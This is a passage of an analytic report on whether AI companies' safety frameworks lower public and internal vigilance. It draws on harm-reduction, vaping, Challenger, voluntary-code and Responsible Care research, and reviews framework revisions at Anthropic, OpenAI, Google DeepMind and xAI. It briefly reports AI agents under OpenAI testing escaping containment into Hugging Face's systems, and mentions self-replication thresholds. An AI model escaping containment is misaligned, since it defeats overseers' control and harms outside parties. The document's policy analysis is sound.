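R Street Institute's *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real-World Drug Environments* points to a pattern in Packham's results that fits this explanation. (SSPs, or syringe services programs, are needle exchanges.) Deaths jumped in the same year an exchange opened, kept rising for a year or two, and then declined substantially. If an exchange encouraged drug use by gradually changing attitudes toward it, the effect should have started small and grown. R Street also rejects the suggestion that deaths fell because fentanyl had peaked, since fentanyl became even more common after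 2016, when Packham's data end.

Packham's results held up under several checks. Deaths in the two groups of counties had moved together before the exchanges opened. The results were similar when she compared counties within the same state and year, which removes the effect of anything that hit a whole state at once, and when she compared exchange counties with neighboring ones. Deaths from alcohol and road accidents did not rise. These checks make a general decline in health or a slow worsening of the local drug problem unlikely explanations, but they do less to rule out fentanyl that arrived in a particular county at about the time its exchange opened.

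Earlier research had mostly found that exchanges did not increase drug use. Packham objects that much of it used small samples and relied on drug users' own reports, and that some of it compared American cities with countries where treatment was easier to get. *The impact of harm reduction on HIV and illicit drug use* (Ti and Kerr, 2014), for example, drew its favorable conclusion from Vancouver, where harm reduction operated alongside treatment. An American study, *Hospital admissions among people who inject opioids following syringe services program implementation*, found that after an exchange opened in Miami, overdoses fell from 14% to 4% of these admissions, while opioid deaths were rising across Florida. But the study compared different patients before and after the opening, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

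The exchanges also differed in the services they offered. *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 survey in which only 55% of American exchanges ran naloxone programs. Packham's data don't record which services each exchange offered, so she couldn't check whether deaths rose only where exchanges gave out needles without naloxone.

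Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of Packham's study like Alexeev's of the naloxone laws. It would be difficult, because she used restricted death records and HIV data that she had to request from each state. The newest evidence is a June 2026 simulation by researchers at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. They estimated that cutting federal money for exchanges could raise overdose deaths among people who inject drugs by up to 6.9% over five years. Packham's result would imply that the cuts lower deaths. A simulation's results depend on what its builders assume the exchanges do, so this one can't settle whether she was right.

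According to the Cato Institute's *New NBER Working Paper Confirms Needle Exchange Programs Reduce HIV*, a National Review writer soon used Packham's working paper to argue against needle exchanges. Packham herself took a milder position. She thought exchanges alone were not enough and that money for treatment might save more lives.

### Did vaping make smoking respectable again?

Smoking is a better subject for studying normalization, because researchers have asked teenagers the same questions about it for many years. By 2010, advertising bans and smoke-free laws had made smoking less visible in Britain, and young people had turned against it. Then e-cigarettes spread, and some public health experts feared that seeing people vape would make smoking seem normal again, because the two look so similar.

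This worry differs from the one in Cawley and Dragone's model, where vaping can lead people to cigarettes by addicting them. A girl who never vapes can't become addicted to it, but she might come to think better of smoking after watching her friends vape.

Hallingberg and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2020 study that combined national surveys from 1998 to 2015, covering about 248,000 pupils aged roughly 13 and 15 in England, Scotland and Wales. They used segmented regression, which fits a trend to the years before an event and checks whether the trend changes afterward. They tested for a change at 2010, when e-cigarettes were starting to become popular and few rules applied to them.

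The share of pupils who had ever smoked kept falling at about the same pace. Approval of smoking fell faster after 2010, the opposite of what would be expected if smoking were being normalized. The only result that might worry supporters of vaping is that regular smoking declined slightly more slowly, with an odds ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.08). If the odds that a pupil smoked regularly had been falling by 10% a year, this ratio would mean that they now fell by about 6% a year. But the declines in drinking and cannabis use slowed much more over the same period, so something that affected teenage risk-taking in general is a more likely explanation for all three slowdowns than renewed interest in cigarettes.

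The surveys ended before cheap disposable vapes became popular with British teenagers, so they can't rule out a later effect. A 2025 New Zealand study by Egger and colleagues used a similar method over a longer period, from 1999 to 2023. It found, however, that smoking among 14- and 15-year-olds fell more slowly after 2010. In 2023, about 12.6% had tried a cigarette, compared with the 6.6% projected from the earlier trend.

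That second figure comes from extending a steep decline for thirteen years, and steep declines often level off for reasons other than vaping. The study also dates the change to 2010, when very few New Zealand teenagers vaped. It measured whether teenagers smoked, not what they thought of smoking, so even if vaping was responsible, it could have acted through addiction rather than a change in norms.

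In the United States, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 1.7% in 2024, according to the government's yearly survey. Vaping rose to 27.5% in 2019 and then fell to 7.8% by 2024. The decline in smoking would be hard to explain if vaping had done much to make cigarettes respectable. Smoking might have fallen even faster without vaping, but by 2024 it couldn't have fallen much further.

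Studies that follow individual teenagers have had different results. A 2025 umbrella review by Golder and colleagues, which summarized earlier reviews, found that young people who vaped were about three times as likely to start smoking later as those who didn't. One explanation is that vaping is a gateway to smoking, because teenagers get used to nicotine and move on to cigarettes. Another is that the same things lead people to do both. A boy who likes taking risks and whose father smokes would be more likely than his classmates to try both, and he might well try vaping first because vapes are easier to get.

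In 2020, Kim and Selya compared American students who were alike in these ways and found that shared risk factors accounted for most of the connection between vaping and smoking. No study can measure every shared risk factor, so the rest of the connection may or may not be a gateway effect. Begh and colleagues reviewed 123 studies in 2025 and concluded that young people who vape are more likely to smoke later, but that it isn't clear whether one causes the other. Across whole populations, they found very weak evidence that smoking falls as vaping rises.

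Laws against flavored vapes offer another test. If vaping made smoking more acceptable, discouraging vaping should have reduced smoking too. In a 2024 study of American adults under 30, Friedman and colleagues found that, compared with other states, those that restricted flavors saw daily vaping fall by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rise by 2.2 points. Many of these young adults seem to have used vaping as a substitute for cigarettes.

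Overall, vaping probably didn't make smoking more acceptable to young people, though it may have led some of them to smoke. But vaping was less likely to legitimize smoking than a safety framework is to legitimize AI development, because e-cigarettes are a separate product that people can like while still despising cigarettes. Health campaigns against smoking also continued, and e-cigarette makers had their own reasons to present smoking as the worse choice. An AI framework applies to the same company building the same dangerous models, so anyone it reassures becomes more comfortable with those models.

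"Light" cigarettes may be a closer parallel. Tobacco companies sold them as a milder kind of smoking, but the Institute of Medicine notes that people smoked them more intensively. In 2006 an American federal judge found that the companies had promoted them as less harmful while knowing that they weren't, partly to keep worried smokers from quitting. This was safetywashing, and it was fraud because the cigarettes were no safer. To draw the same conclusion about an AI safety framework, someone would have to show that its protections were similarly ineffective.

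### When an organization gets used to its own warnings

People at a company can lose their sense of danger without any change in public opinion. In a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalization of deviance. Unlike normalization as the word is used above, it concerns people inside an organization, who break a safety rule or ignore a warning, see that nothing terrible happens, and gradually come to treat what they did as normal.

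The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The rings weren't supposed to burn, but engineers found erosion after several flights. They studied the damage and judged it tolerable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because freezing weather might stop the rings from sealing. They were asked, in effect, to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they couldn't. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

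Vaughan found that managers had followed procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA had something like a framework's stopping rule. After serious erosion on a flight in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight up to the last one.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are set up to drift in the same way. It identifies four conditions that recur in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes: people are under pressure to produce, they take past success as proof of safety, information about dangers doesn't reach those who could act on it, and outside overseers lose their independence. American regulators,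 for example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

If they are right, a framework could make the problem worse. A company releases a model that passed its tests, and no disaster follows. Managers take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound, so they approve the next, more powerful model more easily, while still following the framework at every step. This differs from risk compensation because the managers' confidence would come from a growing record of lucky escapes rather than from a new safeguard.

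Some of what Barkett and colleagues say about AI is well documented. Companies write their own frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Several safety researchers have resigned and publicly accused their employers of putting products first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their containment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape was a warning sign, but it would show normalization of deviance only if OpenAI came to regard such escapes as acceptable, and the paper has no evidence that it did.

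Barkett and colleagues' most important claim is that the burden of proof has shifted, so that people at AI companies must now prove a model dangerous to stop its release. They call this shift structurally identical to the one at NASA. To support this, they cite Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of a race, a 2014 book on superintelligence, and two papers on competition and cooperation between AI developers. None of these records how a company decided to release a model. Vaughan, by contrast, had thousands of pages of documents and testimony from inside NASA.

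Some public evidence counts against the claim. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards without proof of danger, and OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. Both treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, as NASA did at first, before it came to see O-ring erosion as routine. A company could still become less cautious after a few more uneventful releases.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had examined them so thoroughly, and such investigations follow disasters. An airline or a power station that tolerated the same small faults for decades without an accident would not have been chosen. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends badly. They also concede that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and rewritten policies could equally come from organizations learning under difficult conditions.

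It does propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. Companies that are learning would revise their frameworks after new safety findings and make their thresholds more exact or more demanding. Companies that are drifting would revise their frameworks after competitors' moves and loosen the rules.

Anthropic's 2026 revision shows how hard it will be to tell drift from learning. The company justified it partly by competition, which sounds like drift, and partly by inconclusive tests, which sounds like learning. OpenAI's rewrite may be easier to classify because it follows an accident. If the new version requires stronger containment before agents can be tested, OpenAI will have treated the escape as a warning. Redefining such escapes as an expected result of testing would look much more like the drift seen with the O-rings.

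## Do voluntary industry codes weaken the demand for regulation?

Chemical, car and soft drink companies are more like AI companies than drug users or smokers are. These companies write the codes they promise to follow, profit when people trust them, and can lobby against laws they dislike. Coca-Cola, for example, publicizes its pledges to reduce plastic waste, and has supported laws requiring refundable bottle deposits in some places while opposing them in others.

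If voluntary codes convince people that an industry is dealing with its own problem, those people may stop asking for a law. Researchers have tested this by telling voters, activists and officials about voluntary programs and then asking what laws they wanted. Others have studied what companies did once they had a code, which matters because replacing a law with a weak code does far more damage than replacing it with a strong one.

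### Why companies regulate themselves

In a 2017 paper, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad modeled a company that causes some harm, a government that could pass a law against it, and activists who could organize a boycott. The company would prefer to do nothing. If it has to act, it prefers its own code to a law, because the code costs it less. The government wants the harm to stop, but passing and enforcing a law is expensive, so it would rather the company acted first. So each side has a reason to wait for the other.

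A simplified version with invented numbers shows how long the government and the company might wait. Suppose the harm amounts to $5 million a year and a law would cost the government $10 million. If the government waits a year, it accepts $5 million of harm for a chance to save $10 million, which makes sense only if the company is at least 50% likely to act that year. The company saves $2 million for each year it delays its code, but a law would cost it $8 million more than the code would, so it will wait only if the chance of a law that year is at most 25%. In equilibrium, each side acts just often enough to keep the other willing to wait. The company acts at a rate of 0.5 a year and the government at 0.25, so the average delay before either acts is 1/(0.5 + 0.25) years, or 16 months. If the company could not regulate itself, the government would gain nothing by waiting and would legislate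 at once.

Egorov and Harstad conclude that self-regulation saves the government money but causes delay. When there is a real threat of government regulation, companies regulate themselves to prevent a law, which benefits them and hurts activists. Without that threat, companies act only to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit because they would otherwise have got nothing. By this logic, an AI framework published when a strict law was likely would be much more suspicious than the same framework published when lawmakers had no interest in the subject.

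Companies can also adopt voluntary practices to encourage regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) cites earlier theoretical work in which a company adopts an expensive practice to bring on a law that would impose the same expense on its rivals. An AI company that already pays for weeks of safety testing might want a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

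The model treats the government as a single decision-maker, but politicians respond to other people. Neil Malhotra, a political scientist writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), suggested that companies do more than the law requires partly to reduce support for stricter rules among citizens, activists and politicians. He and two colleagues had tried to measure how well this works.

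### A voluntary program and a proposed ban

Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of a text and then ask everyone the same question. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text must have caused the difference. An ordinary poll can't establish this. If it found that people who trust an industry want fewer laws, they might trust the industry because they dislike laws. The drawback of survey experiments is that people answer within minutes of reading a short, often hypothetical text, without hearing an opponent contradict it or having to cast a vote.

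Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked respondents about six environmental issues. On one issue, respondents read that some people want the American government to ban neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, because they kill bees, while others oppose a ban because crop yields would fall by around 20%. Respondents first said whether they favored the ban. Some were then asked to suppose that every manufacturer had voluntarily begun to give farmers free training in applying the chemicals safely. Others read about a more demanding program, in which the manufacturers also refused to sell to farmers whose crops attract bees. Everyone then said again whether they favored a ban. Another question changed the share of manufacturers taking part, either from all to half or from half to all.

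The other issues followed the same pattern, and the voluntary step usually fell far short of the proposed law. The fuel law would have required 60 miles per gallon from every new car. In the modest voluntary program, carmakers promised 40, when existing rules already required an average of 38 or 39. In another scenario, the government might ban the sale of bluefin tuna, and fishing companies promised to stay out of 20% or 40% of the waters where the fish live.

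The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 who had signed a climate change petition. Malhotra and colleagues also surveyed 923 government officials, about three-quarters of them local, and 1,708 members of the public. They converted support for each law to a 0–100 scale. The table gives the approximate change in support after people read about a program.

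| | Whole industry, demanding program | Whole industry, modest program | Half the industry, demanding program | Half the industry, modest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
| Petition signers | −18 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| Officials | −12 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

These effects are large for a few sentences of text, and they are largest among people who care enough about the environment to join a group or sign a petition. Support also fell among the general public. When Malhotra and colleagues repeated the neonics and tuna experiments on about 4,000 people in 2018, average support for a neonics ban again dropped substantially from 59 out of 100.

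The public did not distinguish between demanding programs and modest ones, and officials barely did. Siméon Campos had worried that officials could not tell strong AI frameworks from weak ones, because the difference lies in details. Here a single sentence stated the details, yet the stronger program reduced officials' support for a law by only about three points more than the weaker one. An industry that mainly wanted to avoid a law would have little reason to adopt the stronger version.

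### Why it matters how many companies join

In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that support fell "only when nearly all companies" in an industry took part. To find the threshold, they surveyed another 608 officials and varied the share of companies taking part in smaller steps. Each official answered on four issues, and the ranges below cover the averages for the first, second, third and fourth issue they saw.

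| Share of companies taking part | Change in officials' support for the law |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1 to −4 |
| 55% | −1 to −2 |
| 75% | −4 to −5 |
| 95% | −7 to −11 |
| 100% | −12 to −16 |

Support fell by about five points when participation rose from 95% to 100%, more than it fell between 75% and 95%, so the last few companies seem to matter disproportionately. One likely reason is that while some companies hold out, a law has an obvious purpose. It would make them comply and stop them from undercutting the companies that already do. Once every company has joined, supporters of a law have to argue that the program itself isn't good enough, which is a harder case to make to someone with little time for the details.

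Universal participation also suits the companies. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) explains that a broad but shallow code serves an industry best, since it protects all members from political pressure and no member gains an advantage by spending less than the rest.

But the word "only" was too strong, and the published abstract of Malhotra and colleagues has "most strongly" instead. Most of the figures for half-industry programs come from people who compared them with whole-industry programs in the same survey, and half looks weak next to full participation. People who hear about real companies' promises in the news don't usually have a more complete program to compare them with. Counting only the first program each person read about on the first issue gives different results. Among Audubon supporters, a program joined by half the industry lowered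 support by 6 to 8 points, compared with 17 to 19 for one joined by the whole industry. Among officials, the drops were 4 and 9 points.

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks, but others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, haven't. If AI is like insecticides, such partial participation should only slightly weaken the demand for a law. But voters who have heard only of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may well think the whole industry participates.

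### When a company's example helps a law

Corporate action can also increase public demand for regulation. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, a description of a research project on this question, uses the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. A customer who hears about it might decide that the market is protecting hens and that no law is needed. She might also learn from the news that cages are a problem, and conclude from McDonald's decision that farmers can manage without them.

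Dana and Nadler ran two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, and found that an announcement by companies can *increase* support for a law requiring the same practice. The effect depended on the respondent's politics. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes what is apparently the same result as a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. A plausible explanation is that conservatives who discount environmentalists' demands may listen when a large business reaches the same conclusion, while liberals who already wanted the law have less room to increase their support.

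Kim and colleagues then tried to settle the matter with two experiments on more than 2,800 Americans, using pledges that real companies had made. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most striking analysis after seeing the data. In the first experiment, people who read about Coca-Cola's efforts on plastic waste supported a bottle deposit law about as much as people who didn't. Reading about the efforts made people think better of the company's morality and credibility, but didn't make the company more persuasive when it took a side on the law.

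For the second experiment, the researchers chose conditions in which opinion should have been easy to change. They returned to neonics, which few people have firm views on, and described Walmart's efforts to protect bees, backed by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation *rose* by about 3 points out of 100. Answers to further questions suggested why the change was so small. People who read about Walmart thought it less likely to oppose a law, and that belief was associated with more support for the law. But they also thought that somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. The two effects nearly canceled out.

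Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a whole industry joins a program, and this time support for regulation did not fall. Among only the respondents who passed a check on the information they were given, support fell by less than two points. These results seriously weaken the earlier finding, or at least the case for an effect of that size.

### Why the experiments disagree

The most important difference is probably in the laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary program, such as a ban on an insecticide whose makers were training farmers to use it. In the studies by Dana and Nadler, the law would have required what companies had already begun to do voluntarily. A company that sells only cage-free eggs has shown that this is practical and may now want its competitors to do the same, whereas training farmers to use an insecticide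 gives nobody a reason to think that farming without it is practical.

The number of companies differed too. Malhotra and colleagues got their largest effects from whole industries, while Coca-Cola and Walmart acted alone, so a law could still have regulated other companies. Respondents to the earlier survey were also told to suppose that companies had kept their word, whereas people reading about Walmart's real promises could doubt them.

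None of this explains why Kim and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect with a whole industry, but the date might. By 2023 the news was full of ESG, the environmental, social and governance goals that companies set themselves, and the researchers were concerned enough about this to ask whether people already believed that companies were making such efforts. Telling people something they already assume shouldn't change their minds. If people did already assume it, an experiment would find no effect even if years of corporate promises had weakened the demand for laws, because it would measure only the effect of one more promise.

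The distinction between the two kinds of law also applies to AI. California's law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks resembles a law requiring cage-free eggs, while a ban on training more powerful models resembles a ban on neonics. Companies' frameworks could raise support for laws like California's and lower support for a ban. If so, Paul Christiano, who expected frameworks to make regulation easier, and Campos, who expected them to crowd out anything stricter, would both have been right about the laws they had in mind.

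### When somebody exposes the promise

If an industry uses a weak code to avoid a law and critics show that the code is hollow, the public could turn on the industry and demand a stricter one. Kolcava tested this on 2,112 Swiss voters in late 2019. Some read about voluntary efforts by supermarkets or car importers, such as the supermarkets' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, or almost 5% of the plastic waste from Swiss households. Others read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing, the environmental counterpart of safetywashing. A comparison group read a neutral description of a procedure in the Swiss parliament.

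People who read the accusation had less faith in self-regulation and were less inclined to think that profit and environmental protection go together, but their views about laws changed only modestly. Voters on the political right, whose earlier opinions the accusation contradicted most, were more likely than others to respond by wanting regulation. Kolcava concludes that short-term shifts in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies honest, and that organized petitions and campaigns matter more.

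Anthropic dropped some of its 2023 promises even though critics held it to them. The Swiss result suggests that exposing a company's broken promises reduces trust in the company but does little to bring a law closer, unless somebody organizes the people who are annoyed.

### Experiments about AI

Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on AI companies' safety commitments, by telling some people about the frameworks or the Seoul commitments, telling others nothing, and comparing the two groups' support for a law. There are many polls and a few experiments on related questions.

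The closest published result comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), in which 2,142 Americans saw messages that presented AI's environmental effects as either good or bad. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. So good news about AI can weaken the demand for regulating it. But a company's promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous is different from good news about the environment, because the promise reminds people of the danger as it reassures them.

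The correlational evidence is also inconclusive. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who trusted AI companies more tended to support regulation less, although the result depended on whether the analysis controlled for how risky they thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI.

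Lundgren and Tallberg also asked who should make the rules. They showed people pairs of imaginary policies that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. The preference for governments over companies was only about a quarter as large. Brazilians slightly preferred to leave the rules to companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents overall didn't mind whether governments or companies were in charge of rules for the workplace, though they did for policing and war. People seem to care much more about whether somebody makes AI safe than about who does it, which is roughly the attitude they would need for a voluntary code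 to reassure them.

Polling suggests that American voters may be harder to reassure with voluntary codes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its figures call for some caution.

One figure from the AI Policy Institute looks like the neonics result. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative. Some of that drop must come from the format, since nearly any option loses support when a survey adds another popular one. The same voters also wanted the government to set the standards, so the poll is evidence that a milder law can take support away from a stricter one. Whether a company's promise could do the same is still an open question.

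### When regulators relax

Opinion matters less if officials respond to companies directly. In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary program called 33/50, in which more than 1,200 companies pledged to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by more than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found that the program reduced pollution and that companies that joined received fewer inspections. Inspectors appear to have reasonably paid less attention to companies that were polluting less. This is close to the bargain in Egorov and Harstad's model, where both sides save money if the company does its part.

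The bargain fails if companies gain trust but don't keep their promises. Participants in the survey experiments didn't have to find out whether the voluntary program worked. The chemical industry has an unusually long record of how well such programs work.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian chemical makers drew up a code called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Companies promised to prevent pollution, run their plants safely, prepare for emergencies and talk to people living nearby.

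Responsible Care did not prevent all regulation. A 1986 federal law already required factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. Without those public reports, researchers would have had no good way to check whether the code worked.

In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared emissions from American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Because big plants release more than small ones and some chemicals are much more poisonous than others, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than comparable companies, and after the program started, they improved more slowly than companies outside it.

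The slower improvement reflects badly on the code, because dirtier companies usually have more cheap improvements left to make, and these had promised to make them. It doesn't prove that the code did harm, since companies chose whether to join the association, and those that joined may have had older plants or harder problems. King and Lenox blamed the slower improvement on the lack of penalties. Every member could use the program's good name even if it had changed nothing, so a company could leave the improvements to others.

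Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in 2013, using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They compared members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that taking part in Responsible Care *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants in their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline.

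A companion study by the same two economists complicates this. It found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by about two-thirds. Both results could be right. An explosion is expensive for the company and reminds the public of Bhopal, so members had strong reasons to prevent one and to press one another to do the same. Slightly higher routine emissions do not attract press coverage. The code seems to have worked against accidents, the danger that had frightened the industry into writing it.

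The accident findings are more encouraging for AI frameworks than the pollution figures, because the frameworks mostly address catastrophes. But chemical accidents were common enough for managers to learn from and economists to count, while an AI company can go years without a disaster whether or not its precautions are good.

In the 2000s the trade association tightened its rules, requiring members to publish figures on their performance and to hire outside auditors, who would certify that each company had a working system for managing its environmental and safety risks. Both pollution studies cover only the years before this change, when companies policed themselves. Certification makes it harder to join for the reputation and do nothing. But a company with loose procedures can still pass, because the auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures. The same limit would apply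 to audits of AI frameworks.

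## Have safety frameworks delayed or changed what AI companies release?

A safety framework restrains a company only if it leads the company to do something it wouldn't have done anyway. Economists could test whether Responsible Care did this because they had thousands of chemical plants to compare. For AI, the evidence is limited to a few frameworks, which companies keep rewriting, and a few models that companies delayed, restricted or cancelled.

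### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. The company has revised the policy eight times since then. The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

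| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept the promise, but made full tests less frequent and stopped fixing them in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added thresholds for state weapons programs and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the list of thieves its security must stop |
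| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause alone |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Noted that it may still pause by choice |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let its oversight trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research |

Before 2026 Anthropic kept the promise but changed what could trigger it. The original policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had set, didn't require those safeguards, and made it a reason for further tests instead. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level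 came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Both decisions may have been right on technical grounds, but they made it less likely that Anthropic would have to stop.

The promise also had an exception. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

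Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic now promises to delay a model for safety's sake in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The policy defines this as a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding standard. If the effective computing power behind new models had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

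In the first of the two situations, Anthropic is clearly ahead in the race, and it would delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it is safe, and Anthropic would delay until it could do the same. The first obligation ends if a rival catches up, and the second ends if even one competitor can't show that its model is safe. Since the leading companies tend to release comparable models within months of each other, neither obligation is likely to delay Anthropic for long.

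Anthropic still says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why the models' benefits justify those risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, its board and its oversight trust must approve the report. These rules could slow a decision, but they don't determine the outcome.

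Many outsiders consider this a broken commitment, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, while defenders reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The promise apparently never stopped a training run in the 29 months it was in force. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others carry on, "has not yet arisen". The promise may still have pushed staff to finish safeguards before they were needed, but Anthropic dropped it before anyone could see whether the company would keep it when doing so required a large sacrifice.

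### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, sorted models into four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. It also set up a team effort to look for dangers nobody had listed yet. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the levels to high and critical and removed the search for unlisted dangers from the document.

The same revision let OpenAI lower its requirements. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

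Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions elsewhere. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so a dangerous model might not cross it if a rival's model could do the same thing. They worry that each company's standard then depends on everyone else's, and that one company lowering its safeguards gives the others permission to follow. OpenAI's conditions would slow this decline but not prevent it, because a company that promises only to stay somewhat safer than the least safe company can keep that promise and still lower its safeguards as the other company does. The companies' own association has argued, on the other side, that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors ignore theirs.

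OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. When it had to apply the framework's highest level in August 2026, it tightened its rules.

OpenAI also had to write many of those rules at short notice, because its framework specified when to act but left out most of the detail about what to do. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had complained that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and the complaint turned out to be fair. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, while its models were already in training.

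In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI later argued that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. It borrowed the idea from aviation and nuclear power, and called the full version something to work toward. If OpenAI makes this requirement binding, its framework could delay building models as well as selling them.

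### Google DeepMind and xAI choose vaguer words

Google DeepMind made its framework less exact between versions 2.0 and 3.0, both from 2025. In the threshold for models that speed up AI research, it had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but now mentions only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". It changed a statement that it *would* update its safety arguments after new tests to say that it *may*. It replaced the names of the three councils responsible for oversight with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model.

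Stelling and colleagues compared the two texts line by line and found no explanation for these changes. They point out that a company can improve its practice while simplifying its public documents, so the new wording doesn't prove that Google DeepMind became less careful. But it does make it harder for outsiders to catch the company breaking a rule, because they can check at least roughly whether AI research has doubled in speed, while the company decides what "substantially" means.

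xAI's record is worse. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, without publishing the usual report on the model's test results. A draft isn't a promise, but the thresholds didn't hold back the release, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

### How much of the Astra delay came from the framework?

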